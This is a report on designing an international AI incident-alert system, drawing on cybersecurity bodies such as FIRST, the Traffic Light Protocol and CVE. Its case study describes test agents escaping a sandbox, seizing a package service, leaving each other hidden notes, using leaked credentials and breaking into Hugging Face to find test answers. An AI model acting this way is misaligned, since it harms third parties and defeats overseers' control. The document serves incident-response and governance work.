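# Open standards and international technical bodies as the basis for a shared AI incident-alert system

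## What a shared AI incident-alert system would do

A shared AI incident-alert system would let an organisation that finds an AI system causing harm or escaping its limits warn others, at home and abroad, in time for them to act. No such system exists yet. Proposals tend to start from existing arrangements in cybersecurity, where teams have exchanged warnings since the late 1980s, or in aviation, nuclear power or public health. A break-in in July 2026 shows some of what can happen without a shared alert system.

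### The breach of Hugging Face

That month OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment without open internet access, and left some of the usual safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, which did most of the damage. Both ran as agents, programs that take long series of actions without a person directing each one.

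On 8 July, agents reached the internet through an unknown flaw in the service that supplied the sandbox with software packages. They then looked for the answers to the test. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for much of the field, was a likely place to find them, and between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into part of its production systems. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

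Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through monitoring that uses language models to separate real signals from noise. Staff closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. On 16 July the company disclosed the intrusion publicly and said it had reported it to law enforcement. By then it knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not whose system it was. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) considers two possibilities: a commercial model that someone had tricked into bypassing its safeguards, or an open-weight model that anyone can download. The attack actually came from a laboratory's own test models.

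OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. An internal alarm about odd activity went off on 19 July. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. This evidence allowed both companies to trace the intrusion to OpenAI, a week after it ended. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

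Others waited longer for information. The agents had also used accounts on four other services, and OpenAI (2026) was still promising to notify service owners in a 28 July update to its first statement. Fortune (2026) reported that three days after the disclosure, executives at other AI companies were still asking for details and OpenAI could not say when it would provide them. The full account came out on 26 August, together with a separate investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups.

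There had been earlier signs. By late May, agents in training runs had reached the internet and were leaving each other notes in the package service, and one team at OpenAI saw some of this. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the package service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They repaired it, and testing resumed two days later. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders of the July response did not know about the notes or understand what they meant. Agents had also been at Hugging Face before the July breach. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) dates the first hijacked user accounts to May. OpenAI has found no evidence linking that activity to the breach.

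An alert system would not have helped with most of this. Somebody has to recognise a problem before they can warn others, and at OpenAI the people who had seen the notes and the people handling the July outage do not seem to have compared what they knew. A shared system might have shortened the week between 13 and 20 July, when each company held half of the evidence, and the other services' longer wait. That is a fairly modest gain for two companies in the same industry, one already a customer of the other.

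The benefit of a shared alert system would be larger where the parties have no existing contact. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company took a month to tell the Australian government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its own investigation.

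### What counts as an incident

Senders and recipients of AI incident warnings must first agree on what "incident" means. The usual starting point is *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), published by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's expert group spent more than 18 months on the wording, according to *Name it to tame it*, a post on the organisation's AI site.

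In the OECD's sense an AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads to harm, directly or indirectly. The harm can be of four kinds:

- injury to people or damage to their health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
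- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms but has not yet done so. Near misses count as hazards. A serious incident is one that causes severe harm, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The OECD lets each jurisdiction decide what else counts as serious.

The July breach of Hugging Face fairly clearly fits the definition of an incident, because testing a model is part of developing it and the OECD counts financial and reputational damage to an organisation as harm to property. The events of May are harder to classify. An agent that gets out of a sandbox onto the internet is a hazard, but agents also used other people's leaked access tokens to write to Hugging Face that month, and one could argue that this was already an incident. It is even less clear whether the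 July breach was a *serious* incident, and some legal duties to report depend on the answer.

These definitions have begun to move into technical standards. In March 2026 ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, published the first part of a specification for describing AI incidents and finding records of them. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting* (2026) reproduces the OECD's definitions of incident and hazard almost word for word, but takes its definition of "serious incident" from the European Union's AI Act. The Act's definition omits harm to communities, and it replaces the OECD's "serious violations of human rights" with any infringement of obligations under Union law that protect fundamental rights. ETSI calls its specification a global framework, but a regulator in Japan or Brazil could not apply the part about Union law as it stands. The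 specification also does not define a near miss.

A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has, whereas an incident is an event that affects particular people at a particular time. OpenAI's conduct shows why the difference matters in practice. On 6 July, a day after finding that test agents had taken over its package service, the company told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw they had used. Security researchers have long had a routine for reporting flaws to vendors, but there was no equally settled routine for telling other laboratories or governments that the agents had found and exploited the flaw by themselves.

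An alert is a message sent promptly to people who may need to act, whereas a report may only be filed. An open standard is a published specification that anyone may implement, developed through a process open to interested parties. A protocol is a set of agreed rules for how computers or organisations exchange messages.

### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "incident reporting" for several activities that need different designs. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum tried to separate these activities at a workshop on AI incident management held by NIST, the US government's standards institute. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and its scheme is not NIST policy. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes the scheme in more detail.

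| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | All the time | After an event, within a fixed period | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing and repairing the damage |
| Who takes part | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and those affected |

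Response, reporting and sharing all took place in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face's staff responded by replacing credentials over the days after the intrusion. OpenAI reported the case to the European Union's AI Office and shared it in a presentation at the Black Hat security conference. The Forum also runs its own sharing scheme, under which member firms agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. OpenAI is a member, but the company that the agents attacked, Hugging Face, was outside this scheme, the only such channel that the leading developers had built, because it does not belong to the Forum.

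An international alert does not fit neatly into any column of the table. A specific event triggers it, as with a report, but it has to reach many parties quickly enough to help with the response. The Frontier Model Forum warns against reporting deadlines that presuppose a finished analysis of causes, because they lead companies to file premature and unreliable reports. Its members have an interest in the point, since they would face those deadlines, but it is reasonable for formal reports. For an alert, waiting for that analysis would be a mistake. Hugging Face published its warning before the largest question, whose model was involved, had been answered. OpenAI apologised to Australia for a delay caused by holding out for a complete investigation. An alert should therefore require far less of the sender than a report does, and allow for corrections.

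There is more disagreement about near misses. The Forum would leave most of them to voluntary sharing, since broad mandatory rules could make the important cases harder to spot and make firms wary of talking. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends making near-miss reports mandatory. The events at OpenAI in May and June give some support to mandatory reporting, because outsiders learned the lessons only after the harm.

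Work on AI incidents is also divided by subject. NIST plans one line of work on cyberattacks against AI systems and another on misuse and malfunction. ETSI found a similar gap between people concerned with AI security and people concerned with AI safety when it was preparing its specification. The Hugging Face breach involved both subjects. Hugging Face's security team handled it as an intrusion, while OpenAI saw it as a model behaving in a way nobody had intended. Cybersecurity methods carry over well to intrusions and less obviously to unintended model behavior.

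### The organisations that write standards

Several kinds of technical body could write the specifications, and they differ mainly in who can join. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are governments, though companies and universities take part in its technical work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) each have one national member per country, and a company normally takes part through its national body. ETSI is a regional body that the European Union recognises as an official standards organisation. Companies, public authorities and research institutes join it directly, many of them from outside Europe. OASIS and the Linux Foundation are industry consortia, open to companies that pay to join. OASIS publishes formats that security teams use to exchange data about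 threats, and the Linux Foundation hosts open-source software projects and some specifications. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) is an association of the responders themselves. Consortia can often publish faster, but governments tend to give more weight to a text from the ITU or ISO.

### The parts of the system

Matias and Zhang (2026) slightly overstate the gap when they write, in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, that no standards exist for AI incidents. ETSI's specification had been out for seven months by then, and Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), writing on behalf of the OECD, had set out 29 criteria for describing an incident in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. But the OECD framework covers reports and expressly leaves out what anyone should do after an incident, and ETSI notes that today's AI incident databases have no common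 way to find or read each other's records. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) discusses other choices that a file format can't settle, including which kind of agency should run a reporting system and where to set the threshold for compulsory reports.

A working alert system needs seven parts:

- People, organised in response teams, receive a warning, check it and help to contain the damage.
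- An identifier gives each incident a single name, so that two organisations can tell when they are dealing with the same event.
- A record describes the incident in agreed fields with agreed values, which lets a reader in another country understand it without asking the sender.
- A channel carries the alert, under a common protocol, to those who may need to act on it.
- A trigger is the agreed threshold at which an incident goes from the country where it arose to an international level.
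- An incentive, such as a legal duty or protection from liability, gives the organisation that knows first a reason to tell the others.
- A host runs the system from day to day and answers for it when it fails.

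## How cybersecurity response teams coordinate across borders

Computer security response teams warn one another through a voluntary network that now reaches more than 110 countries. It grew team by team, without a founding treaty, often after an attack had shown that some part of the internet had no one to contact.

### From one worm to a worldwide network

On 2 November 1988 a worm, or self-replicating program, spread to thousands of computers and brought much of the internet to a halt. Robert Morris, a graduate student, had meant it as a harmless experiment. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020) describes how computer scientists at American universities stopped the worm in about two days by phoning and emailing people they knew. They could not always tell whether a file offered as a repair was another virus, or whether a caller who claimed to be from MIT really was.

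Within weeks DARPA, the US defence research agency that sponsored the internet, set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. The agency and the university agreed to it with a handshake, and after a week four people were working there part-time. Their main job was to answer the phone at any hour. Some of the first staff had no background in computer security, so they took down the details and passed them to someone who did. Callers did not know the person on the phone, so they had to trust the centre itself. William Scherlis, who helped to found it, told Communications of the ACM that the idea was to create a venue where institutions could safely share information they might not want to make public.

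When a second worm spread in October 1989, scientists at different sites analysed it independently, and small errors in their analyses hid the fact that they were all looking at the same program. In 1990 CERT/CC and ten other teams formed a joint system. They renamed it the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) in 1992, because the old name suggested that everything revolved around the American centre. It largely did, since nine of the eleven founding teams belonged to US government agencies, and in March 1993 only five of the 21 members were from outside the United States, all of them European.

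National teams started for more local reasons. In 1992 hackers used computers at three Australian universities to attack government sites in the United States and Europe. NASA was subsidising Australia's network connection, so the universities stood to lose money. The Australian government refused to fund a response team, but the universities started one anyway. It became AusCERT, which served the whole country. Japan's team grew out of a working group of network engineers and later received money from a ministry. Korea's government led the creation of its team as part of a plan to grow the economy through the internet. CERT/CC helped many of these teams start, partly out of self-interest, since hackers abroad were attacking American networks.

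FIRST had 59 members in 1996. Houle counted 188 members in 41 countries in *FIRST* (2007), and slides by FIRST (2017) give 387 members in 83 countries. By January 2026 there were more than 820 members, according to SecurityBrief's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026).

FIRST describes its participants as teams that work together voluntarily. Governments have sometimes formally backed such cooperation only after it began. In 2005, officials from China, Japan and Korea agreed that their countries' teams should cooperate, but the teams had already held a joint exercise in 2004. Working without a treaty let responders begin at once with whoever was willing, but it also means that no member is obliged to respond when another contacts it.

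### How a case crosses a border

An early case from around 1991 shows the basic pattern, when two hackers in Denmark tried to get into NASA's computers. Denmark's research network had no response team, so NASA contacted both CERT/CC and the computing centre that ran the network. With help from CERT/CC and the Danish police, the centre identified and caught the hackers. The network set up its own team that summer, and by 1993 the team had joined FIRST.

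A response team today would handle such a case in roughly five steps:

1. **A report arrives.** The team has told the people it serves what kinds of incident it handles and how to reach it. Staff log the report under a tracking number.
2. **The team validates it.** FIRST (2020) expects each team to have written criteria for deciding whether a report describes an incident, how urgent it is, and whether it belongs with other reports.
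3. **The team finds a trusted counterpart abroad.** Each FIRST member names two representatives, gives an emergency telephone number and states whom it serves. In a country without a member team, the sender has to do what NASA did and look for the network's operator.
4. **The team shares what it knows under a handling label.** The label tells the recipient how far the information may travel. Teams often encrypt the message as well.
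5. **The two teams coordinate the fix.** The counterpart deals with the network in its own country, and the first team looks after the victim and warns others who may be exposed. Neither can give orders in the other's country, and either may bring in the police.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre belongs to FIRST, so in the Medicare case another member would have had a better contact than a public inbox. But a contact directory would not have shortened OpenAI's wait for its own investigation to finish.

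The network can also be slow. FIRST assesses applicants with a questionnaire called SIM3, which suggests that teams respond to each other's reports within two working days, but FIRST does not require this. The July intrusion at Hugging Face began on a Saturday and was over by Monday, so a team could have met this standard and still not replied until Tuesday.

### Vetting members and labelling information

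Teams will send sensitive information only to people they expect to protect it, so FIRST checks applicants before admitting them. Its procedure has 15 steps and takes about seven months (FIRST, 2023).

A team applying to join FIRST must find two full members to sponsor it. It then assesses itself with the SIM3 maturity model and must reach a minimum level on 11 points, including its mandate, its authority and the definition of whom it serves. The main sponsor, which should come from outside the team's parent organisation, visits the team in person or by video and writes a report. Both sponsors write letters of support. FIRST's secretariat and membership committee check the application, all members can object, and the board votes.

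The visit checks whether a team is organised well enough to keep information secret. FIRST says a visit "will not make a candidate team trusted" and that trust may come later, through working together. Because the application process takes seven months, an AI company that wanted to use the network in an emergency would need to have applied long before.

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) governs what members do with information they receive. A British government body created the scheme in 1999, and FIRST began to standardise it in 2015 (Help Net Security, *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*). The current version (FIRST, 2022) has four labels, one of which has a stricter variant.

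| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual people who receive it |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, such as peers and partner organisations, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

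Under FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, the sender chooses the label and can add further restrictions. A recipient needs the sender's explicit permission to share the information with more people than the label allows. A team that ignores a label will probably receive less information from the others afterwards, which may be the main reason the scheme works.

Labels let a sender warn a few people without telling everyone. In July 2026 OpenAI could have sent the owners of the four other affected services a short AMBER message as soon as it knew which accounts the agents had used, and added the technical details later. It might also have answered some of the questions from other AI companies in a GREEN message. The labels would not have settled who was entitled to receive either message.

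### What ISO/IEC 27035-4 adds

FIRST's rules cover joining the network and handling information inside it, but give less guidance on how several organisations should manage one incident together. *Information technology — Information security incident management* (ISO/IEC 27035-4), published in December 2024, covers this subject. It gives guidelines for organisations of any type or size, and for a coordination team if they decide to have one.

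Under the standard, the organisations go through the usual stages of incident handling together: plan and prepare, detect and report, assess and decide, respond, and learn lessons. Four principles apply throughout: timeliness, clear roles and responsibilities, common understanding, and confidentiality. The standard also gives guidance on setting up sharing relationships, running joint exercises and building trust.

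For AI incidents, the guidance on roles is probably the most useful part of ISO/IEC 27035-4. In July 2026, neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had an agreed role in the other's investigation. But the standard is voluntary, so it does not oblige a company to contact another company it has no relationship with. It also addresses information security incidents, so it fits an agent that breaks into a server better than a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice.

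### Whether standards were enough

In 1998 responders wrote down how a good team should behave, in a set of expectations issued by an internet standards group in June and a handbook published by CERT/CC in December. Slayton and Clarke argue that this did not solve the problem of trust, because teams could agree on how to act without being confident that a particular team would do so. In their account, that confidence depended on the people and institutions behind the standards.

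The slow response to the Melissa virus is weaker evidence of a failure of trust than it first appears. When the virus spread around the world in March 1999, FIRST needed almost four days to collect reports from its members and put together a global picture. Klaus-Peter Kossakowski, who co-wrote the handbook, recalled that most of the map was blank. The blank areas were mainly places with no team to ask, so they showed a shortage of capacity.

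The European teams' next step supports the argument better, because they had the written standards and still wanted someone to check who was following them. In 2000 Kossakowski and a Dutch colleague, Don Stikvoort, launched Trusted Introducer, a service that lists teams and accredits those that can show they follow good practice. By the end of 2001 it had listed 55 teams but accredited only eight. An invitation from the OpenCSIRT Foundation (2025) shows that the service was still accrediting teams that year. Stikvoort regarded accreditation as a precondition for trust, but he thought people could only build trust personally. At a European training course for new responders, participants kept asking for more time to get to know each other, so the organisers added a Friday-night social event.

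European teams also tried to automate the exchange of incident data with a common format called IODEF. The format allowed so many options that partners had to negotiate separately how to fill it in, and Stikvoort mocked how general it was. Teams used it with partners they already trusted. This was partly because the format was too complex, and a simpler one might have spread further.

Encryption is the best evidence that coordination does not depend entirely on personal acquaintance. By 1998 FIRST required every applicant to supply a public key, a piece of code that other teams could use to encrypt messages to the applicant and verify messages from it. Teams that had never met could then rely on each other's messages. Slayton and Clarke accept that such tools partly replaced personal acquaintance. FIRST's growth to 820 teams also suggests this, since their staff cannot all know one another.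 Slayton and Clarke's history stops around 2005 and relies heavily on interviews with seventeen early leaders, who may remember their friendships as more decisive than they were.

Standards can settle who sent a message and how the recipient should treat it, but whether someone will disclose an embarrassing failure seems to depend much more on who the recipient is. This matters for AI companies, which compete with one another. In 1997 a FIRST task force expected commercial response teams to have trouble cooperating because of competition and confidentiality agreements with customers. That worry faded over time, probably in part because many responders kept their contacts as they moved between universities, governments and companies. AI laboratories might also come to cooperate, but it would likely take years, and a published specification would not speed it up much.

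### Where the network fails

A team can be suspended from the network for political reasons, whatever its technical record. In 2019 FIRST suspended Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, on legal advice after the United States changed its export rules. FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei* quotes FIRST's director, Chris Gibson, as saying that everyone should work to limit the impact of such rules on incident responders. FIRST is a US corporation, so it could do little to act on that view. In March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it suspended the Russian security company Kaspersky. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Kaspersky’s statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (2022) objected that the decision called the principle of trust into question.

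Kaspersky had an obvious interest in saying so, but the practical problem is real. Companies and governments in many countries use Huawei's equipment, and they still need to reach Huawei's response team when someone finds a flaw in it. An AI alert network run by a body in one country would face similar legal limits.

Informal ties between responders seem to survive bad relations between governments fairly well, as long as no law forbids the contact. In the early 2000s, hackers in China and Korea repeatedly attacked Japanese networks over wartime grievances, yet response teams from all three countries took part in the 2004 exercise. The teams belonged to a regional association, the Asia Pacific CERT, which also translated between its members' languages during incidents.

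Uneven capacity is a more ordinary and perhaps larger problem. No South American team joined FIRST until 2002, and no African team until 2010. Dozens of countries still have no member. The ITU helps governments set up national teams and, according to a FIRST flyer, helps them apply to join. But a team that formally exists may still be unable to do much with a warning. With British government funding, FIRST now runs a project called Actioning Alerts and Advisories that trains national teams in the Bahamas, Cameroon, Malawi, and Trinidad and Tobago. An AI alert would reach the same small teams, and most of them would also need someone who understands AI systems.

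### Extending response teams to AI

In 2023 the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, the home of CERT/CC, created an AI Security Incident Response Team to analyse threats and incidents involving AI, from commercial products to defence systems, and to research how to handle them. People can report AI vulnerabilities and attacks to the team (Lucariello, *Carnegie Mellon Software Engineering Institute Forms AI Security Incident Response Team*). This covers security well, but it has no obvious place for a person whom an AI system has harmed without any attack, for instance through a wrong decision about a benefit claim.

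In November 2025, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under OASIS, released a framework that adapts NIST's general incident response method to AI (CoSAI, 2025). Before an incident, a company should list its AI systems and record their prompts, tool use and memory changes. To contain an attack, responders may have to restore an earlier version of a model or clear instructions that an attacker has planted in an agent's memory. CoSAI also supplies step-by-step, machine-readable playbooks for poisoned training data, malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, tampering with an agent's memory, poisoned reference documents, and stolen cloud credentials.

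All of CoSAI's playbooks are for a company whose own AI system has come under attack. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into someone else's servers. A team following the playbooks would have found little about whom to contact in that situation. The framework does include guidance on sharing information and templates for writing to regulators, but it mainly covers how a single organisation defends itself.

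The *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from the Japan AI Safety Institute, a government body, defines an AI incident as unexpected behaviour by an AI system that departs from ethical norms or safety standards by more than society or an organisation will tolerate. The definition applies whether or not anyone has attacked the system and, unlike the OECD's, does not require harm. According to the book, staff often detect an AI incident as an ordinary security incident and only find out afterwards that an AI system caused it, as later happened in the Hugging Face case.

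The framework, called the AI Incident Response System (AI-IRS), measures an organisation's readiness on two scales. Observability is how well staff can follow what an AI system is doing and why, and controllability is how precisely they can stop the part that has gone wrong. For an AI agent, the institute proposes recording every call to an outside service and every change to the agent's memory, and being able to block each of these without shutting down the whole system. The institute also envisions a second AI that works out the cause of an incident and chooses the smallest intervention that will contain it. This is a plan for the future, and it carries the risk that the second AI could also be wrong.

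Better records and finer controls might have helped OpenAI in May and June, but they would have done less about the poor communication between its teams. In his *AI-IRS* slides on the framework, Nimura (2026), the institute's chief researcher, notes that the book does not specifically describe how to evaluate the readiness of an organisation rather than its AI system.

Of these three efforts, the Japanese one is the closest to an international alert. The Japan AI Safety Institute calls for common data formats, a common response protocol and an early warning network through which organisations would share signs of trouble in AI systems. Participants would see different amounts of information, share only what was necessary, and agree in advance how to correct false alarms. The book describes this network in about a page and does not specify who would run it. In May 2026, Nimura still listed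 the formats, protocols and network among what was needed.

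## Common identifiers and the risk of a single operator

Response teams that exchange warnings need to know whether they are talking about the same problem, as the confusion over the 1989 worm showed. Since 1999, the security field has addressed this for software flaws with Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that gives each disclosed flaw its own number. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the list with US government funding, which came within hours of running out in April 2025.

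### How a flaw gets its number

A CVE number combines a year with a serial number, as in CVE-2026-109618. A flaw normally gets one in four steps:

1. **Someone reports the flaw,** usually to the company or project that makes the software.
2. **A numbering authority assigns a number.** The authorities include companies, open-source projects and response teams, each with an agreed scope. Microsoft, for example, numbers flaws in Microsoft products. There were more than 460 authorities by September 2025, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Unveils Roadmap to Modernize CVE Program*. MITRE steps in for most products that no other authority covers.
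3. **The authority writes a record.** It contains the number, a description of the flaw, the affected product and versions, and at least one public reference. Many records also give the type of weakness and a severity score.
4. **The authority publishes the record** in the list, which anyone may search or copy. Before that, the number can be "reserved", so that the people working on a repair can already use it in private.

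A Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) number lets organisations that have never been in contact refer to the same software flaw. A software maker puts the number in a security notice, a scanning tool reports it on a hospital's server, and a response team abroad includes it in a warning about an attack. The hospital's staff can then connect all three without comparing descriptions. Governments can also use the numbers to specify which flaws must be fixed. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue, listed by CVE number, of flaws that attackers have already exploited. Under a directive described in the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), federal agencies have as little as three days to fix the most critical of them.

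This only works if each number refers to exactly one flaw. In the summer of 2026 one authority was grouping several flaws in a single record because, it said, it had too many to handle separately. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 5 August note the objection that grouping disrupts tools that need to tell flaws apart. If a record covers five flaws, someone warned that attackers are using "it" cannot tell which of the five to look for. By 2 September, according to that day's minutes, the Board planned to change the relevant "should" in its rules to "must" and to draw up penalties that could end in an authority's removal.

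Other parts of the system work less well than CVE numbers. Tom Alrich, who leads a group working on product identifiers, complained that a large and growing share of new records lack a machine-readable name for the affected software (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). Without that name, a scanning tool may be unable to match the flaw to a product. NIST runs a separate database that adds severity scores to CVE records. According to *Policy Pulse*, an inspector general found that those scores matched independent assessors' only 12% of the time and that its backlog had grown to more than 27,000 entries. People can still use a CVE number when its severity score is wrong or missing, which is a good argument for naming problems separately from judging them.

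The CVE list had 321 entries in 1999 and now has more than 300,000, according to Rijo (2026), in *CVE*. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) gives 48,171 new entries for 2025. Authorities had published more than 67,000 by mid-September 2026, and O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, cites a forecast of 96,000 for the full year. Much of the increase comes from AI tools that find flaws in ordinary software. Jerry Gamblin, an analyst who forecasts CVE volumes, warned against alarm over such figures at a conference in July. He argued that CVE is a naming programme, so a longer list partly means that people are finding and documenting more of the existing flaws (talk summarised in CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes*, 2026).

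AI companies may soon issue many of the CVE numbers themselves. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let them assign numbers to flaws that their models discover. But two companies' models may find the same flaw, and the program's Board was still discussing duplicates and credit when it met on 19 August, according to its minutes.

### The funding scare of April 2025

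On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its government contract would lapse the next day. The existing list would stay online, but MITRE told the security journalist Brian Krebs that it would add no new entries after 16 April. Yosry Barsoum, a MITRE vice president, expected a break in service to harm national databases, security tools, incident response and critical infrastructure, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). CISA, which held the contract, was facing deep cuts to its budget and staff.

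Security professionals were alarmed throughout the day. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reports that CISA extended the contract late that night, using an option in it. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* (2025) reports that the contract was worth $57.8 million and that the extension was for 11 months, to 16 March 2026. CISA did not answer the outlet's questions about what would happen after that.

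The list never stopped, so the episode does not show how much damage a real lapse would do. Had it stopped, some authorities would presumably have kept assigning numbers from blocks already reserved, and copies of the old records would have survived. But there would have been no agreed place to publish new records, and within weeks tool makers might have started using their own names. The scare prompted people to prepare alternatives. Members of the CVE Board announced a non-profit that could take over the work, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program’s ‘Quality Era’* (2025), and a response centre in Luxembourg launched a numbering system with no central operator.

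### Who pays and who decides

CISA wants to keep the programme. Its *Mandate, Mission, and Momentum* argues that private operators would have conflicts of interest and might put shareholder value ahead of national security. That is a fair objection to a commercial owner, but it hardly applies to a non-profit, which has no shareholders. A government agency also has interests of its own, as users in other countries know.

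Brumfield (2026) reported in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* that CISA and MITRE have renegotiated their CVE contract so that it is no longer about to expire. Her sources said that CVE appeared to have become a protected line in CISA's budget instead of an optional expense. This makes another accidental lapse much less likely, though a later administration or Congress could still cut the funding.

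A proposal in Congress would have given the programme a legal basis and a 15-member board. The House did not vote on it, and CISA officials warned that rigid rules could make the programme slower to adapt, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

At the end of 2026, CVE still has one funder, one main contractor and a Board that meets under American sponsorship. The 24 people on the Board's attendance list include staff of CISA, NIST, MITRE and companies such as Microsoft, Red Hat and Panasonic, but nobody from another country's government. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, notes in *CVE at a Crossroads* that CVE's annual operating budget is not public. It proposes turning CVE into a "Global Vulnerability Catalog" that several governments, companies and charities would fund and govern together. The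 catalogue would only name flaws and keep the basic records, and each country or region would run its own services on top of it.

Europe has meanwhile taken on more of the existing CVE programme. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, now supervises 20 numbering authorities, eight of which it took over from MITRE (Bada, 2026, *Comment l'ENISA est devenue un pivot du programme CVE en neuf mois*). One of the newcomers is NATO's communications agency. This spreads the work across more people and would give Europe experienced staff if it ever had to run a list alone, but ENISA's authorities still publish to the same American-funded list.

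### Numbering without a centre

The Luxembourg alternative is Global CVE (GCVE), which the country's Computer Incident Response Center (CIRCL) supports. Each GCVE numbering authority has its own number, which is part of every identifier it issues. An identifier that begins GCVE-1, for instance, comes from CIRCL. Two authorities therefore cannot issue the same identifier by accident, and neither needs a central office to assign it a block of numbers or approve its records. Each authority publishes its records on its own site, and CIRCL keeps a shared directory of the authorities and their sites that software can use to collect all the records.

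Existing CVE numbers fit into the scheme under the prefix 0, so a tool can read both systems. CIRCL still decides who enters the directory, so the scheme retains some central control. But if CIRCL disappeared, the authorities could keep numbering and publishing while someone else maintained a copy of the directory.

ENISA opened the European Union Vulnerability Database in May 2025 to give Europeans a public source of information on security flaws, including whether attackers are using them and how to limit the harm. The database gives each entry a European number but, as the Institute for Security and Technology notes, it builds on CVE identifiers. If CVE stopped, Europeans could still consult the existing records, but the database would lose its main supply of new ones.

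GCVE is the most resilient of the three, but it gives up some consistency. Two of its authorities can unknowingly give the same flaw different numbers, and no central editor will merge the entries. Their records may also range from careful descriptions to a single line. The Institute for Security and Technology fears that if naming becomes fragmented, defenders will have to work out for themselves which flaw an alert refers to. CVE also has duplicates and poor records, as the trouble over grouped flaws shows, but its Board can change the rules for everyone and remove an authority that ignores them.

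For software flaws, one list with several funders looks better than many lists, because scanners check millions of machines against these identifiers and every duplicate creates work for everyone who uses them. GCVE is still worth having as a fallback, particularly because it is compatible with existing CVE numbers. Maintaining a working alternative would also cost far less than building one in the week after a contract lapsed.

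### Flaws and events in AI systems

A CVE number suits a lasting, repairable security defect in a known version of a product. Some AI-related problems fit this description. The flaw that OpenAI's test agents exploited in JFrog's package service in July 2026 was an ordinary software defect, and other customers running the same version would have had it too.

Models are harder to identify. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts, including staff of the main developers. They point out that "Claude" covers several model families, versions and modes, which people reach through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. To fix a problem, developers need to know which version was used and how the user reached it, but most of the reporting systems ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to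 free text. A company can also change a hosted model overnight, and outsiders may then be unable to test the old one. Even if the model has not changed, a prompt that produced a fault once may not do so again.

Hosted AI products can still have CVE numbers. In June 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 for a flaw that let an attacker extract private data from its Copilot assistant by sending the user an email. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, but they could look up what had been wrong.

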